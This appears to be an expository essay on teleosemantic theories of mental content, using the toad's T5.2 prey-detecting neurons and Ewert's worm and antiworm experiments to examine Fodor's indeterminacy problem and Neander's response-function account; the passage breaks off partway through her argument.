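# What the toad's prey detector represents: horizontal indeterminacy in teleosemantics and the naming of neural network features

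## What is disputed about a toad that snaps at a worm?

The toad's prey detector is a standard test case that philosophers of mind use to compare theories of what mental states represent. When an earthworm crawls into a toad's view, the T5.2 neurons in the toad's midbrain fire, and the toad turns towards the worm and snaps. The neurons also fire when an experimenter moves a strip of cardboard lengthwise past the toad, and the toad snaps at that too. Many philosophers agree that the firing represents something, but they disagree about what. They therefore also disagree about whether the toad that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake about what is in front of it or has correctly registered something that happens not to be worth eating.

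Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* lists the main candidates for what the firing means. Drawing on the neuroscience of toads, the philosopher Karen Neander argued that it means a small elongated object is moving in the direction of its longest axis. Some hold that it means there is an edible snack, and others that there is a worm.

The dispute is about the content of the firing. In a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Martinez identifies content, to a first approximation, with correctness conditions. The belief that it is raining in Barcelona, for example, is correct just when it is raining there. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its correctness condition is not met. Whether a particular snap involves misrepresentation therefore depends on which content the toad's state has, as the table shows. Two of the table's cases come from Collier's *Seeing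 Past Causes* (2018): an electrode that makes the cells fire directly, and the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads try to catch although it is distasteful and not part of their prey.

| What sets off the firing | If the content is "small thing moving lengthwise" | If it is "worm" | If it is "prey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary earthworm | correct | correct | correct |
| The distasteful red earthworm | correct | correct | mistaken |
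| A cardboard strip moved lengthwise | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Every candidate leaves some room for error, so the bare fact that toads can get things wrong does not choose between them.

### How a biological function could fix content

The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. Neander and Peter Schulte, in the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), give the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes it, its content must be "a cat or a small fox", and the belief is true. The content of the toad's firing would likewise include cardboard. Only some causes can count as the right ones, and the philosophers in this debate want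 a naturalistic account of which ones do, without already assuming minds or meanings.

Teleosemantic theories look for the standard in biology. Biologists say that a heart's function is to pump blood, even if the heart is too diseased to pump. Most teleosemanticists explain such claims by evolutionary history. Neander (1991) defined an item's function as what earlier items of the same type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. Hearts have always made a thumping noise too, but thumping is not part of their function because, as Collier points out, ancestral hearts would have raised their owners' fitness just as much if they had been silent.

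A function in this sense carries a standard that an item can fail to meet, and no one has to have intended anything. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, states in two steps how teleosemanticists get from there to content. Take a mechanism M that produces an internal state R:

1. R represents a state of affairs S if and only if M has the function of producing R when S obtains.
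2. M has that function if and only if natural selection favoured M because it produced R when S obtained.

For the second condition to hold, R must have correlated positively with S in the past, meaning that P(S | R) > P(S), and S must have mattered to the organism's fitness. The correlation need not have been perfect. If the toad's cells have the function of firing when prey is there, firing at cardboard is an error, even in a healthy toad.

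### Fodor's frog

Jerry Fodor, who had earlier developed a teleological theory of content and then abandoned it, pressed an objection to such theories in 1990 with the example of a frog. A frog feeds by flicking its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Suppose that where frogs evolved, all the flies were small, dark, moving things and all the small, dark, moving things were flies. Then snapping at flies helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, since these were the same snaps. We can describe the detector's function as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. Only the first description implies that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, and Fodor argued that nothing in the history of selection favours either description. If the choice is up to whoever describes the detector, then so is the content, and the theory has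 not explained content in natural terms.

(Writers on this subject move freely between frogs and toads, and between flies and worms. The frog is usually the leopard frog, which ethologists have studied since the 1950s, while the T5.2 results come from toads. Frogs do not live on flies alone, as Artiga admits while adopting the simplification. The philosophical argument survives all these substitutions; the experimental details do not.)

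Teleosemanticists could reply with a distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984. Artiga describes the child's toy Sober used to explain it, a cylinder with three levels separated by two layers with holes in them, the upper layer having the larger holes. When small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones are shaken in the cylinder, the small red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, since every ball at the bottom is both. But there has been selection *for* smallness alone, because the balls got through the holes because of their size, and their colour made no difference. A red ball that was not small would have stayed above, while a small ball of another colour would have dropped. Similarly, with hearts there was selection *of* organs that thump, but selection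 *for* pumping.

Fodor was wrong to think that selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. If only one of them causally contributed to selection, the function involves that one. Fodor answered that this does not help when the properties are too tightly bound, such as having three sides and having three angles or, on his assumption about the biology, having a heart and having a kidney. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* contains what seems an adequate response. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so they can play different parts in a history of selection however reliably they occur together. And if two properties do not differ in anything they can cause, it is doubtful that they are two properties, or that a theory of what a state refers to has to separate them.

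Many teleosemanticists went further and used Sober's distinction to determine what the frog represents. Kim Sterelny concluded that it represents a fly. Artiga reconstructs the reasoning as follows. If small black things had been pellets and not flies, the detector would never have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The detector's link to flies is therefore more robust than its link to small black things, and blackness and smallness are only the means by which frogs find flies. Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro extended this kind of reasoning to conclude that the content is food, since if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever else was.

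There seems to be no reason to stop at food, and Goode and Griffiths took the reasoning a step further in a 1995 paper that Artiga discusses at length. If food had done nothing for fitness, there would have been no selection for finding it, so by the same test the frog represents a fitness-enhancing thing. The same can be said of any trait that natural selection has shaped, so every representation in every animal would have that one content. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, which may be in the step about the red triangle. A frog that evolved to catch red triangles would have had a different detector, and what natural selection would have favoured in that frog does not determine what the detector in actual frogs is for.

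### Why shape and food can both be what selection was for

Sober's test works on the toy because only one of the two properties had any effect, whereas both did in the frog. Neander made the general point in 1995 with an imaginary population of antelopes. A mutation alters the shape of their haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture in summer. Because they are better nourished, they resist disease, escape predators more easily and leave more offspring. There was selection for all of these effects, since each resulted from the altered haemoglobin and helped it spread. None is merely a side effect of the others, the way the heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping.

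The frog's detector has a history of the same form. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and the catch supplied nutrients that helped the frog survive and breed. The frog needed the detector to respond to visible features in order to catch anything, and a catch with no nutrients would have been worthless to it. Both the visible features and the nutrition were causes, so the appeal to selection *for*, though a good answer to Fodor, gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

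The two descriptions compete very little, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that 200 small things move past a toad in a season and that it has the energy to snap at 100 of them. Of the 200, 100 are long and move lengthwise, and 90 of these are edible. Only 10 of the other 100 are edible. A toad that snaps at random gets about 50 meals. A toad with a detector for long things moving lengthwise snaps at just those 100 and gets 90 meals. Natural selection favours the detector because of the extra meals, about 40 in this case.

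One biologist explains the toad's 40 extra meals by saying that the cells fire at long things moving lengthwise, which are usually edible. Another says that food is present 90 of the 100 times the cells fire, compared with 50 by chance. Both explanations are correct. Both properties also pass the test of correlation, since P(food | firing) is 0.9 and P(lengthwise | firing) is 1, each against a base rate of 0.5. The gain depends both on the detector's sensitivity to shape and on the link between shape and food. A detector blind to shape would get only 50 meals, and so would a good detector in a place where long things moving lengthwise are no more often edible than anything else. The toad gets 90 meals under either description. The descriptions differ only over the 10 snaps at inedible things, which are errors if the content is food but not if it is shape.

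The difficulty does not depend on Fodor's assumption that the two properties always coincide. In the example, one in ten things with the shape lacks the other property, and the difficulty is just as great.

Goode and Griffiths concluded that there is no need to choose between the different descriptions of what a frog detects. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and it makes sense to ask which property it was selected for, because warmth and weight are rival explanations. But warmth and fitness belong to descriptions of the same process at different levels, so they don't compete. Goode and Griffiths applied the same reasoning to the frog, which a population geneticist may describe as detecting fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist as detecting flies and a neuroanatomist as detecting moving black dots. They called the result "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

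Artiga objects that if content varies with the interests of the person explaining, it is no longer a natural fact about the frog, which is what the theory was meant to find. He also denies that the properties stand at different levels in any sense that would let us avoid choosing between them. A coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, and a thing can be black and moving without being food, so we can ask what would have happened if one property had been present without the other. We can't ask what would have happened to a scarlet ball that was not red, because whatever is scarlet must be red.

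The objection about levels is sound, but it does not show that there is only one correct answer. If one property can occur without the other, the two are distinct, but both may still have been causes, as they are in the numerical example. Goode and Griffiths are right that selection for responding to a shape does not exclude selection for getting food, and this point does not depend on levels. The objection about interests is more serious, and anyone who wants to keep both descriptions has to answer it.

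### Three problems, and two uses of "horizontal"

Discussions of the "indeterminacy problem" often run together three difficulties, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

- **Co-extensive properties.** This is Fodor's problem about properties that always occur together in an animal's environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has the name "locally co-instantiated properties" for it, and describes his assumption that flies and small, dark, moving things coincide as unrealistic. The distinction between selection for and selection of deals with a good part of it.
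- **Complex causal roles.** This is the antelope problem. Several properties of the prey each helped to cause the selection of the detector, whether or not they always occur together.
- **Distality.** Between the worm and the T5.2 cells lie the light that the worm reflects, the image on the toad's retina and the signals in the optic nerve. The detector responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped retinal images, so it seems to have the function of responding to both. Why is the firing about the worm and not about the image?

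Fred Dretske's 1986 example shows that whether a representation is in error can depend on how distal its content is. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, which steer them down towards sediment that is nearly free of oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

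Distality concerns *which thing* the toad's state is about. The dispute over the toad, as Garson observes, assumes that the state is about the worm and concerns *which property* it represents the worm as having. A theory can settle the first question and leave the second open. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Millikan's theory does this. On her theory, content depends on what the mechanism that uses the signal needs. That rules out retinal images, because they don't provide food, but it leaves being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous as candidates.

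In this report, "horizontal indeterminacy" means that no fact settles which of several properties of the same object a state represents. Artiga and Garson reverse the terms, calling this the "vertical" problem and using "horizontal" for distality, because they picture the causal chain as a line running from the worm to the brain. Artiga bases his version of the distinction on Godfrey-Smith's *Misinformation* (1989) and also cites Neander's 2017 book.

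The toad's detector was selected through a chain of causes that runs from a moving shape to a fed toad, and this history does not settle which link the detector represents. A teleosemanticist who wants a single answer has to add a principle that picks the link. Neander picks what the detector has the function of responding to, and Millikan picks what the mechanism acting on the signal needs. Carolyn Price has argued that if a theory allows indeterminacy in simple animals, it will be hard to keep indeterminacy out of more complex ones, whose states seem to have quite specific contents. Researchers face a parallel question with artificial neural networks. When they find a feature, meaning a unit or direction in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for something, they have to decide whether to name it after the inputs that activate it or after whatever makes its activity useful.

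## What did experiments show about how toads recognise prey?

The search for a prey detector began in the 1950s, when Horace Barlow, and after him Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded from single ganglion cells in the frog's retina. These are the retina's output cells, and their fibres make up the optic nerve. *The Foundations of Cognition* describes how Lettvin's group put an aluminium dome around the frog's eye and used magnets to move objects inside it. Certain cells fired strongly when a small, dark, convex object moved into their receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect the cell. The philosophers' "small, dark, moving thing" is a fair description of such an object. Barlow and Lettvin suggested that one type of ganglion cell detects flies or bugs. If they were right, the frog's retina picks out the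 prey and the brain only has to aim the tongue.

Otto-Joachim Grüsser later measured ganglion cells in frogs and toads more closely and found no type specific to prey. When a ground beetle crosses the receptive field of a toad's ganglion cell normally, the cell fires moderately. The cell fires more strongly when an experimenter moves the same beetle with its body at right angles to the direction of movement, even though the toad then ignores or avoids it. Such a cell cannot distinguish prey from everything else, so the brain must do this later in the visual pathway.

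### Ewert's cardboard dummies

The German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who studied how nervous systems produce natural behaviour, began by finding out exactly what a toad will hunt. He explains in *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior* (Ewert, 1974) that he chose the common toad because the European frog's motivation changes too quickly for behavioural experiments, whereas a toad gives the same response to the same stimulus many times over and does not easily learn from the tests.

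The toad sat in a glass cylinder while a piece of black cardboard circled it at a constant speed, seven centimetres away, against a white background. A toad that treats the cardboard as prey keeps turning to hold it in the centre of its view, and Ewert counted the turns per minute. Turning comes first in a fixed sequence, before the toad fixates the object with both eyes, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. The count therefore measures how the toad has classified the object before touching or tasting it. The toad completes the rest of the sequence without checking the result, so if the experimenter removes the cardboard just as the toad fixates it, the toad still snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth.

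Ewert started from a black square with sides of 2.5 mm, which at that distance covers about two degrees of the visual field (roughly a thumb's width at arm's length). On its own such a square only just gets a response. He then enlarged it in steps up to 40 mm, in three different ways:

- **Along the direction of movement.** The toads turned more and more often as the bar grew longer, until the response levelled off.
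- **Across the direction of movement.** The toads turned less and less often as the bar grew taller.
- **In both directions at once.** The response to squares rose to a peak at sides of about 5 to 10 mm and then fell. Toads turned away from squares that covered more than 30 degrees, which at seven centimetres means sides of nearly four centimetres.

The first two series show most about what the toad is responding to. A bar of 2.5 by 20 mm has the same area, colour and speed whichever way it lies, and only the angle between its long axis and its path changes. It is among the most attractive dummies in worm configuration, but toads hardly ever hunt it in antiworm configuration. They therefore cannot be responding only to whether something is small, dark and moving.

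Toads distinguish worm from antiworm configurations by the bar's angle to its path, not to the ground, so they treat a horizontal bar moving upwards as antiworm. Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, list other changes that leave the distinction intact, including changes of speed and distance and a switch from smooth to stepwise movement. When Ewert added one upright piece to a bar in worm configuration, making an L, toads hunted it less. When he added a second, making a shallow U, they treated it as an enemy. "Small thing moving lengthwise" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the triggering property.

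Toads do not have to learn this distinction by eating. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that tadpoles, which eat plants, do not make it, but that young toads make it once they have come onto land, before they have any experience of catching prey. The distinction then sharpens as they grow. This suits a theory on which natural selection fixes content, because the individual toad has no earlier history of reward that could fix it instead. Ewert also found that the distinction is clearest in common toads and weakest in water frogs.

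### From the retina to the T5.2 neuron

Ewert then looked for cells whose firing follows the behavioural curves. The toad's retina sends three main classes of ganglion cell to the brain, R2, R3 and R4. Each cell has a roughly circular central region where a moving object excites it, surrounded by a ring where an object inhibits it. Larger squares make the cell fire faster, up to the size that fills the centre. Beyond that size, the square extends into the ring and the cell fires more slowly.

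The three classes differ in the size of the centre, but in all of them firing depends mainly on how far an object extends across its path. Lengthening the object along its path hardly changes the firing. A narrow upright bar and a square of the same height produce almost the same firing in a ganglion cell, although toads hunt the square and not the bar.

The optic nerve carries these signals to brain regions including the optic tectum, which is in the midbrain and contains a map of the visual field, and the pretectal thalamus, which is just in front of the tectum.

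In the tectum, T5.1 neurons combine signals from R2 and R3 cells and fire faster as an object extends further along its path. In the pretectal thalamus, TH3 neurons combine signals from R3 and R4 cells and fire faster as an object extends further across its path. T5.1 neurons excite T5.2 neurons, and TH3 neurons inhibit them. A T5.2 neuron therefore fires strongly when an object is long in the direction of its movement and short in the other.

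| Cell type | Place | Width of excitatory field | What mainly raises its firing | Correlation with turning, antiworm bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 4–6° | small objects | 0.8 |
| R3 | retina | 8–10° | medium-sized objects | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 12–16° | large dark objects | 0.3 |
| T5.1 | tectum | 20–30° | extension along the path | 0.5 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 40–50° | extension across the path | 0.2 |
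| T5.2 | tectum | 20–30° | extension along the path, if the object is narrow across it | 0.9 |

The last column comes from Ewert and colleagues, who recorded from paralysed toads while bars of increasing length crossed the cells' receptive fields. They sampled 10 cells in each retinal class, 20 T5.1 neurons, 21 TH3 neurons and 18 T5.2 neurons, and correlated the average firing of each class with the average turning of 20 toads. For bars in worm configuration the correlation was 0.9 for every class, but this doesn't show how closely the size of each class's response matches the toads' behaviour. A correlation coefficient measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not how steeply, so a cell whose firing rises slightly can score as well as one whose firing rises sharply. The classes differ more clearly for antiworm bars, where the T5.2 neurons match the toads' behaviour best. The R2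 cells come fairly close, so some of the processing already happens in the retina.

The circuit could tell the two configurations apart by subtraction, as in this example with invented firing rates. The stimulus is the 2.5 by 20 mm bar, the T5.2 neuron's output is assumed to be the T5.1 rate minus the TH3 rate, and the toad is assumed to turn when that output exceeds 15 impulses per second.

| Configuration (all rates invented) | T5.1 excitation | TH3 inhibition | T5.2 output | T5.2 output without TH3 |
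|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Antiworm | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

With both inputs working, the toad turns towards the bar in worm configuration and ignores it in antiworm configuration. Ewert and colleagues measured this kind of contrast with the formula D = (W − A)/(W + A), where W and A are the responses to the same bar in worm and antiworm configuration. D is 1 when only the worm configuration produces a response and 0 when the two responses are equal. With both inputs, D is 23/27, or about 0.85. Without the TH3 input, D drops to 10/50, or 0.2, and both outputs pass the threshold, so the toad should hunt the bar in either configuration.

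The same arrangement can make the response to squares peak at an intermediate size. A larger square increases both excitation and inhibition, so the response peaks if excitation grows faster at first and inhibition grows faster later. The real interaction is more complex than subtraction, but there is good evidence that one input excites and the other inhibits. Ewert found that electrically stimulating the thalamus suppresses the response of T5.2 neurons (which he then called Type II) to moving objects.

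The T5.2 neuron's receptive field is about as wide as it is tall, and the difference between worm and antiworm arises from the order in which a moving shape passes over it. The circuit therefore needs neither an elongated receptive field nor a separate detector for each direction of movement. Ewert contrasts this with the visual cortex of monkeys, which needs a great many cells with elongated fields because each responds to only one orientation.

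### The same neuron before and after a lesion

The correlations compare the activity of neurons in paralysed toads, which cannot hunt, with the behaviour of other toads. Ewert's group was able to study neural activity and behaviour in the same animal by recording from single T5.2 neurons in toads that were free to move.

When the 2.5 by 20 mm bar crossed the neuron's receptive field in worm configuration, the neuron's firing rose to a strong burst. This burst predicted the toad's turn towards the bar, which began shortly after the firing peaked. When the same bar crossed in antiworm configuration, the neuron fired only one or two impulses and the toad sat motionless. In another test, a neuron whose receptive field lay straight ahead of the toad quickly increased its firing before the toad snapped, then stopped firing during the snap.

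The experimenters then used a second electrode to destroy tissue in the pretectal thalamus on the same side of the brain, and kept recording from the same neuron. It now fired strongly at the bar in antiworm configuration, and a burst also preceded the toad's turn towards that bar. Neither the neuron nor the toad still distinguished the antiworm configuration from the worm configuration. This is what we would expect if the lesion removed the inhibitory term from the subtraction, but whether such a toad misrepresents what it sees depends on the theory of content.

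Ewert reports that toads whose thalamic-pretectal region had been removed turned towards every moving stimulus, including ones that normally signal danger, and no longer fled from anything. Removing the region on one side of the brain had this effect throughout the opposite visual field, while small lesions affected only small patches of that field.

The lesion is strong evidence that pretectal inhibition gives the T5.2 neuron its selectivity, though it did more than remove a single inhibitory input. The neuron's receptive field grew, and the neuron began to fire when nothing was moving. Toads with such lesions also hunted images that moved across their retinas only because the toads themselves were moving, and they could no longer judge distance. The pretectal region evidently has several functions, and the lesion disrupted all of them.

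Ewert's group also found that electrically stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains T5.2 neurons makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were present. The direction of the turn depends on which part of the tectal map is stimulated. An electrode excites many cells at once, so the experiment shows that the region can start a hunt, but not whether T5.2 neurons could do so alone.

### Size, hunger and learning

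Over a range of distances, toads choose dummies by their actual size, an ability known as size constancy. A 10 mm dummy covers about 6 degrees of the toad's visual field at 95 mm and about 23 degrees at 25 mm. If toads judged size by visual angle, prey of a good size would appear too large to an approaching toad before it could snap.

The tectal cells also show size constancy. In paralysed toads, both retinal and tectal cells respond to the angle an object covers. In toads that can move, the retinal cells still do, but the tectal cells respond to the object's actual size. The toad must therefore combine the size of the image with an estimate of distance. It can do this with one eye, perhaps by using the focusing of the lens or the way images shift as it moves, but the neural mechanism is still unclear. The finding is useful for the distality problem because it means that the firing of the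 tectal cells, unlike that of the retinal cells, tracks a property of the object rather than of its image.

How strongly the T5.2 neurons fire depends on the toad's own state as well as on the object it sees. Their responses are extremely weak in toads that have eaten their fill, and also in hungry toads during the mating season, when toads do not hunt. Ewert reports that in inattentive toads, a bar in worm configuration produced weak firing and no hunting. The neurons still fired a little more for worm than for antiworm, so they still carry information about shape when a toad is not hunting. Electrically stimulating the striatum, a structure in the forebrain, made an inattentive toad respond to prey, but triggered no hunting when no prey was in view.

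Experience can change what toads hunt, although Ewert remarked that they are hard to condition. When experimenters repeatedly fed a toad mealworms by hand, its normal selectivity for prey weakened, and it began to hunt large moving objects that an untrained toad avoids, including the hand. When the experimenters then damaged the posterior ventromedial pallium, a part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus, the toad lost the learned response and again preferred objects in worm configuration. Ewert hypothesises that the pallium learns to associate the hand with the worm and reduces the pretectal inhibition of the tectum, leaving the inherited circuit in place.

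Toads can also tell apart objects that the circuit for shape responds to in the same way. If a toad sees one wormlike dummy repeatedly, it stops responding. A second dummy of the same dimensions but with different markings may then restore the full response. Toads therefore discriminate more finely than the worm and antiworm curves suggest, and the limits of their vision can't be inferred from the T5.2 neurons alone.

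### What the experiments leave in dispute

Ewert and colleagues distinguish cells that are sensitive to a configuration, cells that are selective among configurations, and cells that are specific to one configuration. T5.2 neurons are selective, but they also respond at an intermediate level to squares, and no cell in the study was specific. Ewert therefore warns against calling T5.2 neurons worm detectors and prefers the term "prey detectors", a choice that matters to Neander's critics.

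T5.2 neurons work with other types of neuron. At least seven types of tectal neuron send fibres to the motor regions of the hindbrain. Some respond to approaching objects, some to movement almost anywhere in the visual field, and others to nearby objects in front of both eyes. Ewert proposes that a combination of active types selects the toad's movement. The toad also needs to know where its prey is, and a single T5.2 neuron locates an object poorly because its field is more than 20 degrees wide. Neighbouring neurons with overlapping fields could do better together. The "prey detector" that philosophers write about is therefore a population of neurons within a larger system.

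Some researchers doubted that the tectum recognises prey at all. In a 1976 review, Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls found no retinal or tectal cells that could recognise prey, and they proposed that recognition depends on the act of catching. Ewert and colleagues replied that the review had misreported their results by attributing to toads a preference for 8-degree bars set across the direction of movement, when the response actually fell continuously as such bars got longer. The recordings from moving toads are a better answer, because a burst that distinguishes worm from antiworm before the toad has moved is hard to reconcile with the theory that toads recognise prey by catching it.

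In 1994, Dicke and Roth proposed a more recent rival account of the wiring, based on work on salamanders, in which signals from the retina stay in separate channels. They found three types of tectal neuron, each receiving input in a different layer of the tectum and sending its fibres out by a different route. They thought each type relayed signals from one type of ganglion cell, carrying information about size and contrast, movement, or overall brightness. On this account, the signals combine only in the hindbrain. If this were also true of toads, no tectal cell would combine information about shape and direction of movement, and T5.2 firing would be a poor candidate for a representation of either prey or worm configuration.

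Ewert replies that in toads, all the tectal neurons with fibres to the hindbrain carry information about size, contrast and movement together. Many tectal neurons also branch across several layers, where they can collect signals from different ganglion cells. The lesion experiment is further evidence against separate channels, because damage outside the direct route from retina to tectum changed what the T5.2 neuron responded to. The evidence favours Ewert for common toads, but it comes largely from his own laboratory. He also chose a species in which the discrimination is unusually sharp, so the circuit may well differ in other amphibians.

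The word "dark" also needs correcting. Most of the experiments used black objects on a white background, but small white objects on black normally set off more hunting. Ewert found that this preference reverses in autumn and winter, when toads hunt less, and that R2 cells in the retina show a corresponding seasonal shift. He suggests that the summer preference suits an animal that hunts at twilight, when prey on the ground is often paler than its surroundings.

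Toads distinguish shapes less sharply, however, when the objects are white on black, and tend to confuse white squares with white bars in antiworm configuration. They snap at the leading end of a black bar in worm configuration, where a worm's head would be, but at the trailing end of a white bar, which they usually miss. In both cases they aim at the edge where the background changes from light to dark as the bar passes. A toad can therefore classify a pale worm as prey and still fail to catch it because of how its eye registers contrast. Philosophers' "small, dark, moving thing" is shorthand inherited from the frog experiments. The property that triggers the toad's response involves contrast in either direction, though the two directions have different effects.

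### Prey detection in zebrafish

The best later evidence comes from zebrafish larvae, which hunt single-celled paramecia within days of hatching and are transparent enough for researchers to watch activity in their neurons. In *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues (2014) held larvae in a gel with their tails free and showed them white dots moving across a black screen. A program trained on several hundred expert-labelled videos separated hunting movements of the tail from ordinary swimming. Dots about 3 degrees across moving at 90 degrees per second set off the most hunting, and dots of 10 degrees set off far less.

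The researchers then imaged the endings of retinal ganglion cells in eight regions outside the tectum. Only the endings in AF7, a small pretectal area, responded to the best dot. They responded most to dots of 2 to 3 degrees and much less to dots above 6 degrees, which closely matched the larvae's hunting. They also responded to live paramecia. When the researchers destroyed AF7 with a laser, the larvae hunted markedly less. Some tectal responses to small objects survived, which suggests that the damage did not simply blind the larvae to them.

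This partly revives Lettvin's and Barlow's idea, because much of the selection for prey in zebrafish seems to take place in the retina. In Ewert's circuit, the pretectal region contains cells that respond to threatening shapes and inhibit hunting, whereas in zebrafish some pretectal cells respond to prey and promote hunting. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* (2017) supports the role found in zebrafish with recordings from freely swimming larvae, whose pretectal cells became active when a paramecium was near.

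Zebrafish larvae resemble toads in other ways. *Prey capture in zebrafish larvae serves as a model to study cognitive functions*, a 2013 review, reports that larvae cannot recognise small objects without certain inhibitory neurons in the uppermost layer of the tectum. So inhibition helps the fish pick out prey too, though it comes from a different place than in the toad. *Experience, circuit dynamics, and forebrain recruitment in larval zebrafish prey capture* (2020) reports that larvae that have never met prey still respond to it, but less often than experienced ones.

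The zebrafish results do not refute Ewert's account of the toad. Semmelhack and her colleagues varied the size, speed and direction of dots, and a dot has no long axis, so their experiments could not reveal a distinction between worm and antiworm configurations. The results do show that one cannot assume all vertebrates share a single plan for detecting prey. An argument about content that relies on the details of the toad's circuit therefore applies only to toads, and extending it to another animal means starting again from that animal's anatomy.

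## Why does Neander conclude that the toad represents a moving shape and not food?

Neander's argument relies on such details of the toad's circuit. When she published "Content for Cognitive Science" in 2006, philosophers had been debating the frog's fly detector for two decades but had mostly ignored what biologists had published on frog and toad vision since Lettvin's 1959 study. Martinez credits her with bringing the debate up to date. She set out her own theory of content in "Toward an Informational Teleosemantics" (2013) and developed it fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017).

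In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) describes the normal trigger for the toad's hunting as a stimulus that is elongated, within certain limits of size, and moving parallel to its longest axis. On her theory, rapid firing in the T5.2 neurons also represents this kind of stimulus. She calls it "worm-like", but it need not be a worm. A cricket or a millipede can be worm-like, and a small mouse can be worm-like for a large toad. A stunned worm that someone strings up and moves sideways is not worm-like.

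Many writers give her view in the older shorthand. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, for example, say she holds that toads represent something small, dark and moving. This leaves out the condition that the object moves along its long axis. A toad that hunted a small black bar moving sideways would be mistaken on Neander's exact content but not on the shorthand, because the bar is still small, dark and moving.

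### Response functions

The theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations that do not involve concepts, such as a state of the visual system that registers the orientation of an edge. It does not cover beliefs and desires, so a thought about tomorrow is not a counterexample, even though tomorrow cannot cause that thought.

Neander's main idea is the response function. To respond, in her sense, is "to be caused by something to do something", and a system has a response function if natural selection favoured it for responding in that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who defend rival versions of teleosemantics, had objected that functions cannot concern causes. On their view, a function is an effect for which natural selection favoured an item, and whatever makes the toad's neurons fire is not one of the firing's effects. If they are right, a theory that bases content on functions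 must look at what the firing causes.

Neander answers with the example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Suppose three animals are active by day and release equal amounts of it. One animal's gland releases the hormone when the light dims, another's when the light brightens, and the third's at random. Natural selection favours the gland that responds to dimming. If we say only that the gland's function is to release melatonin, we leave out the difference that selection acted on. A function can therefore include a cause as well as an effect.

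Millikan had already described such functions in 1984. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin colour to the surface it is sitting on, which it can do only by responding to that surface. Martinez points out that Neander acknowledges the precedent in a footnote. Millikan and Neander therefore agree that response functions exist but disagree about whether they determine content.

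Neander also says that representations have the function of carrying information, and Martinez doubts that this follows. A gland may have the function of releasing melatonin at night, but the melatonin itself has the function of causing sleepiness, not of carrying information about the time. This objection has little force, because Neander means only that the system producing the representation has a response function. Her definition of information is similarly minimal, since one event carries information about another if the other caused it. Millikan argues that no visual system can have the function of maintaining a general correlation between a type of representation and a type of thing, because one person's eyes don't affect what happens in another person's. Neander's definition avoids this argument, because a single visual system can still have the function of responding to what is in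 front of it.

On Neander's theory, a sensory-perceptual representation R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to things that are C, because they are C. The system may respond to C by responding to something closer to the system, such as an image on the retina. A further condition then makes C the content, because responding to the image is only a means of responding to C.

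Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) describe Millikan's reply in their *Introduction* to the volume that contains Neander's 2013 paper. Suppose someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. His presence did not cause the belief, but the belief is true and serves its owner as well as any other true belief. Millikan concludes that natural selection favours mechanisms because they produce true representations, not because they produce them in a particular way.

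A toad could also be right by luck, if an electrode made its T5.2 neurons fire just as a worm crawled into the matching part of its view. Neander's theory allows for this because it assigns content to a type of firing, not to each burst separately. The burst is correct as long as something worm-like is there, whatever caused the neurons to fire. She could answer the rest of Millikan's argument by saying that toads inherit a circuit, not lucky bursts, and that a circuit can contribute to fitness generation after generation only through its regular responses.

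### The argument from causal sensitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the theory to the frog. The same reasoning for the toad, with its assumptions made explicit, runs as follows:

1. Natural selection can favour a system for a disposition only if earlier systems of that type had the disposition.
2. The visual pathways of ancestral toads were disposed to respond to the worm configuration. They were not disposed to respond to nutritional value, because an object's nutritional value made no difference to whether they responded.
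3. Natural selection therefore favoured these pathways for responding to the worm configuration, and cannot have favoured them for responding to nutritional value. Their response function concerns the configuration alone.
4. A sensory-perceptual representation has as its content whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to.
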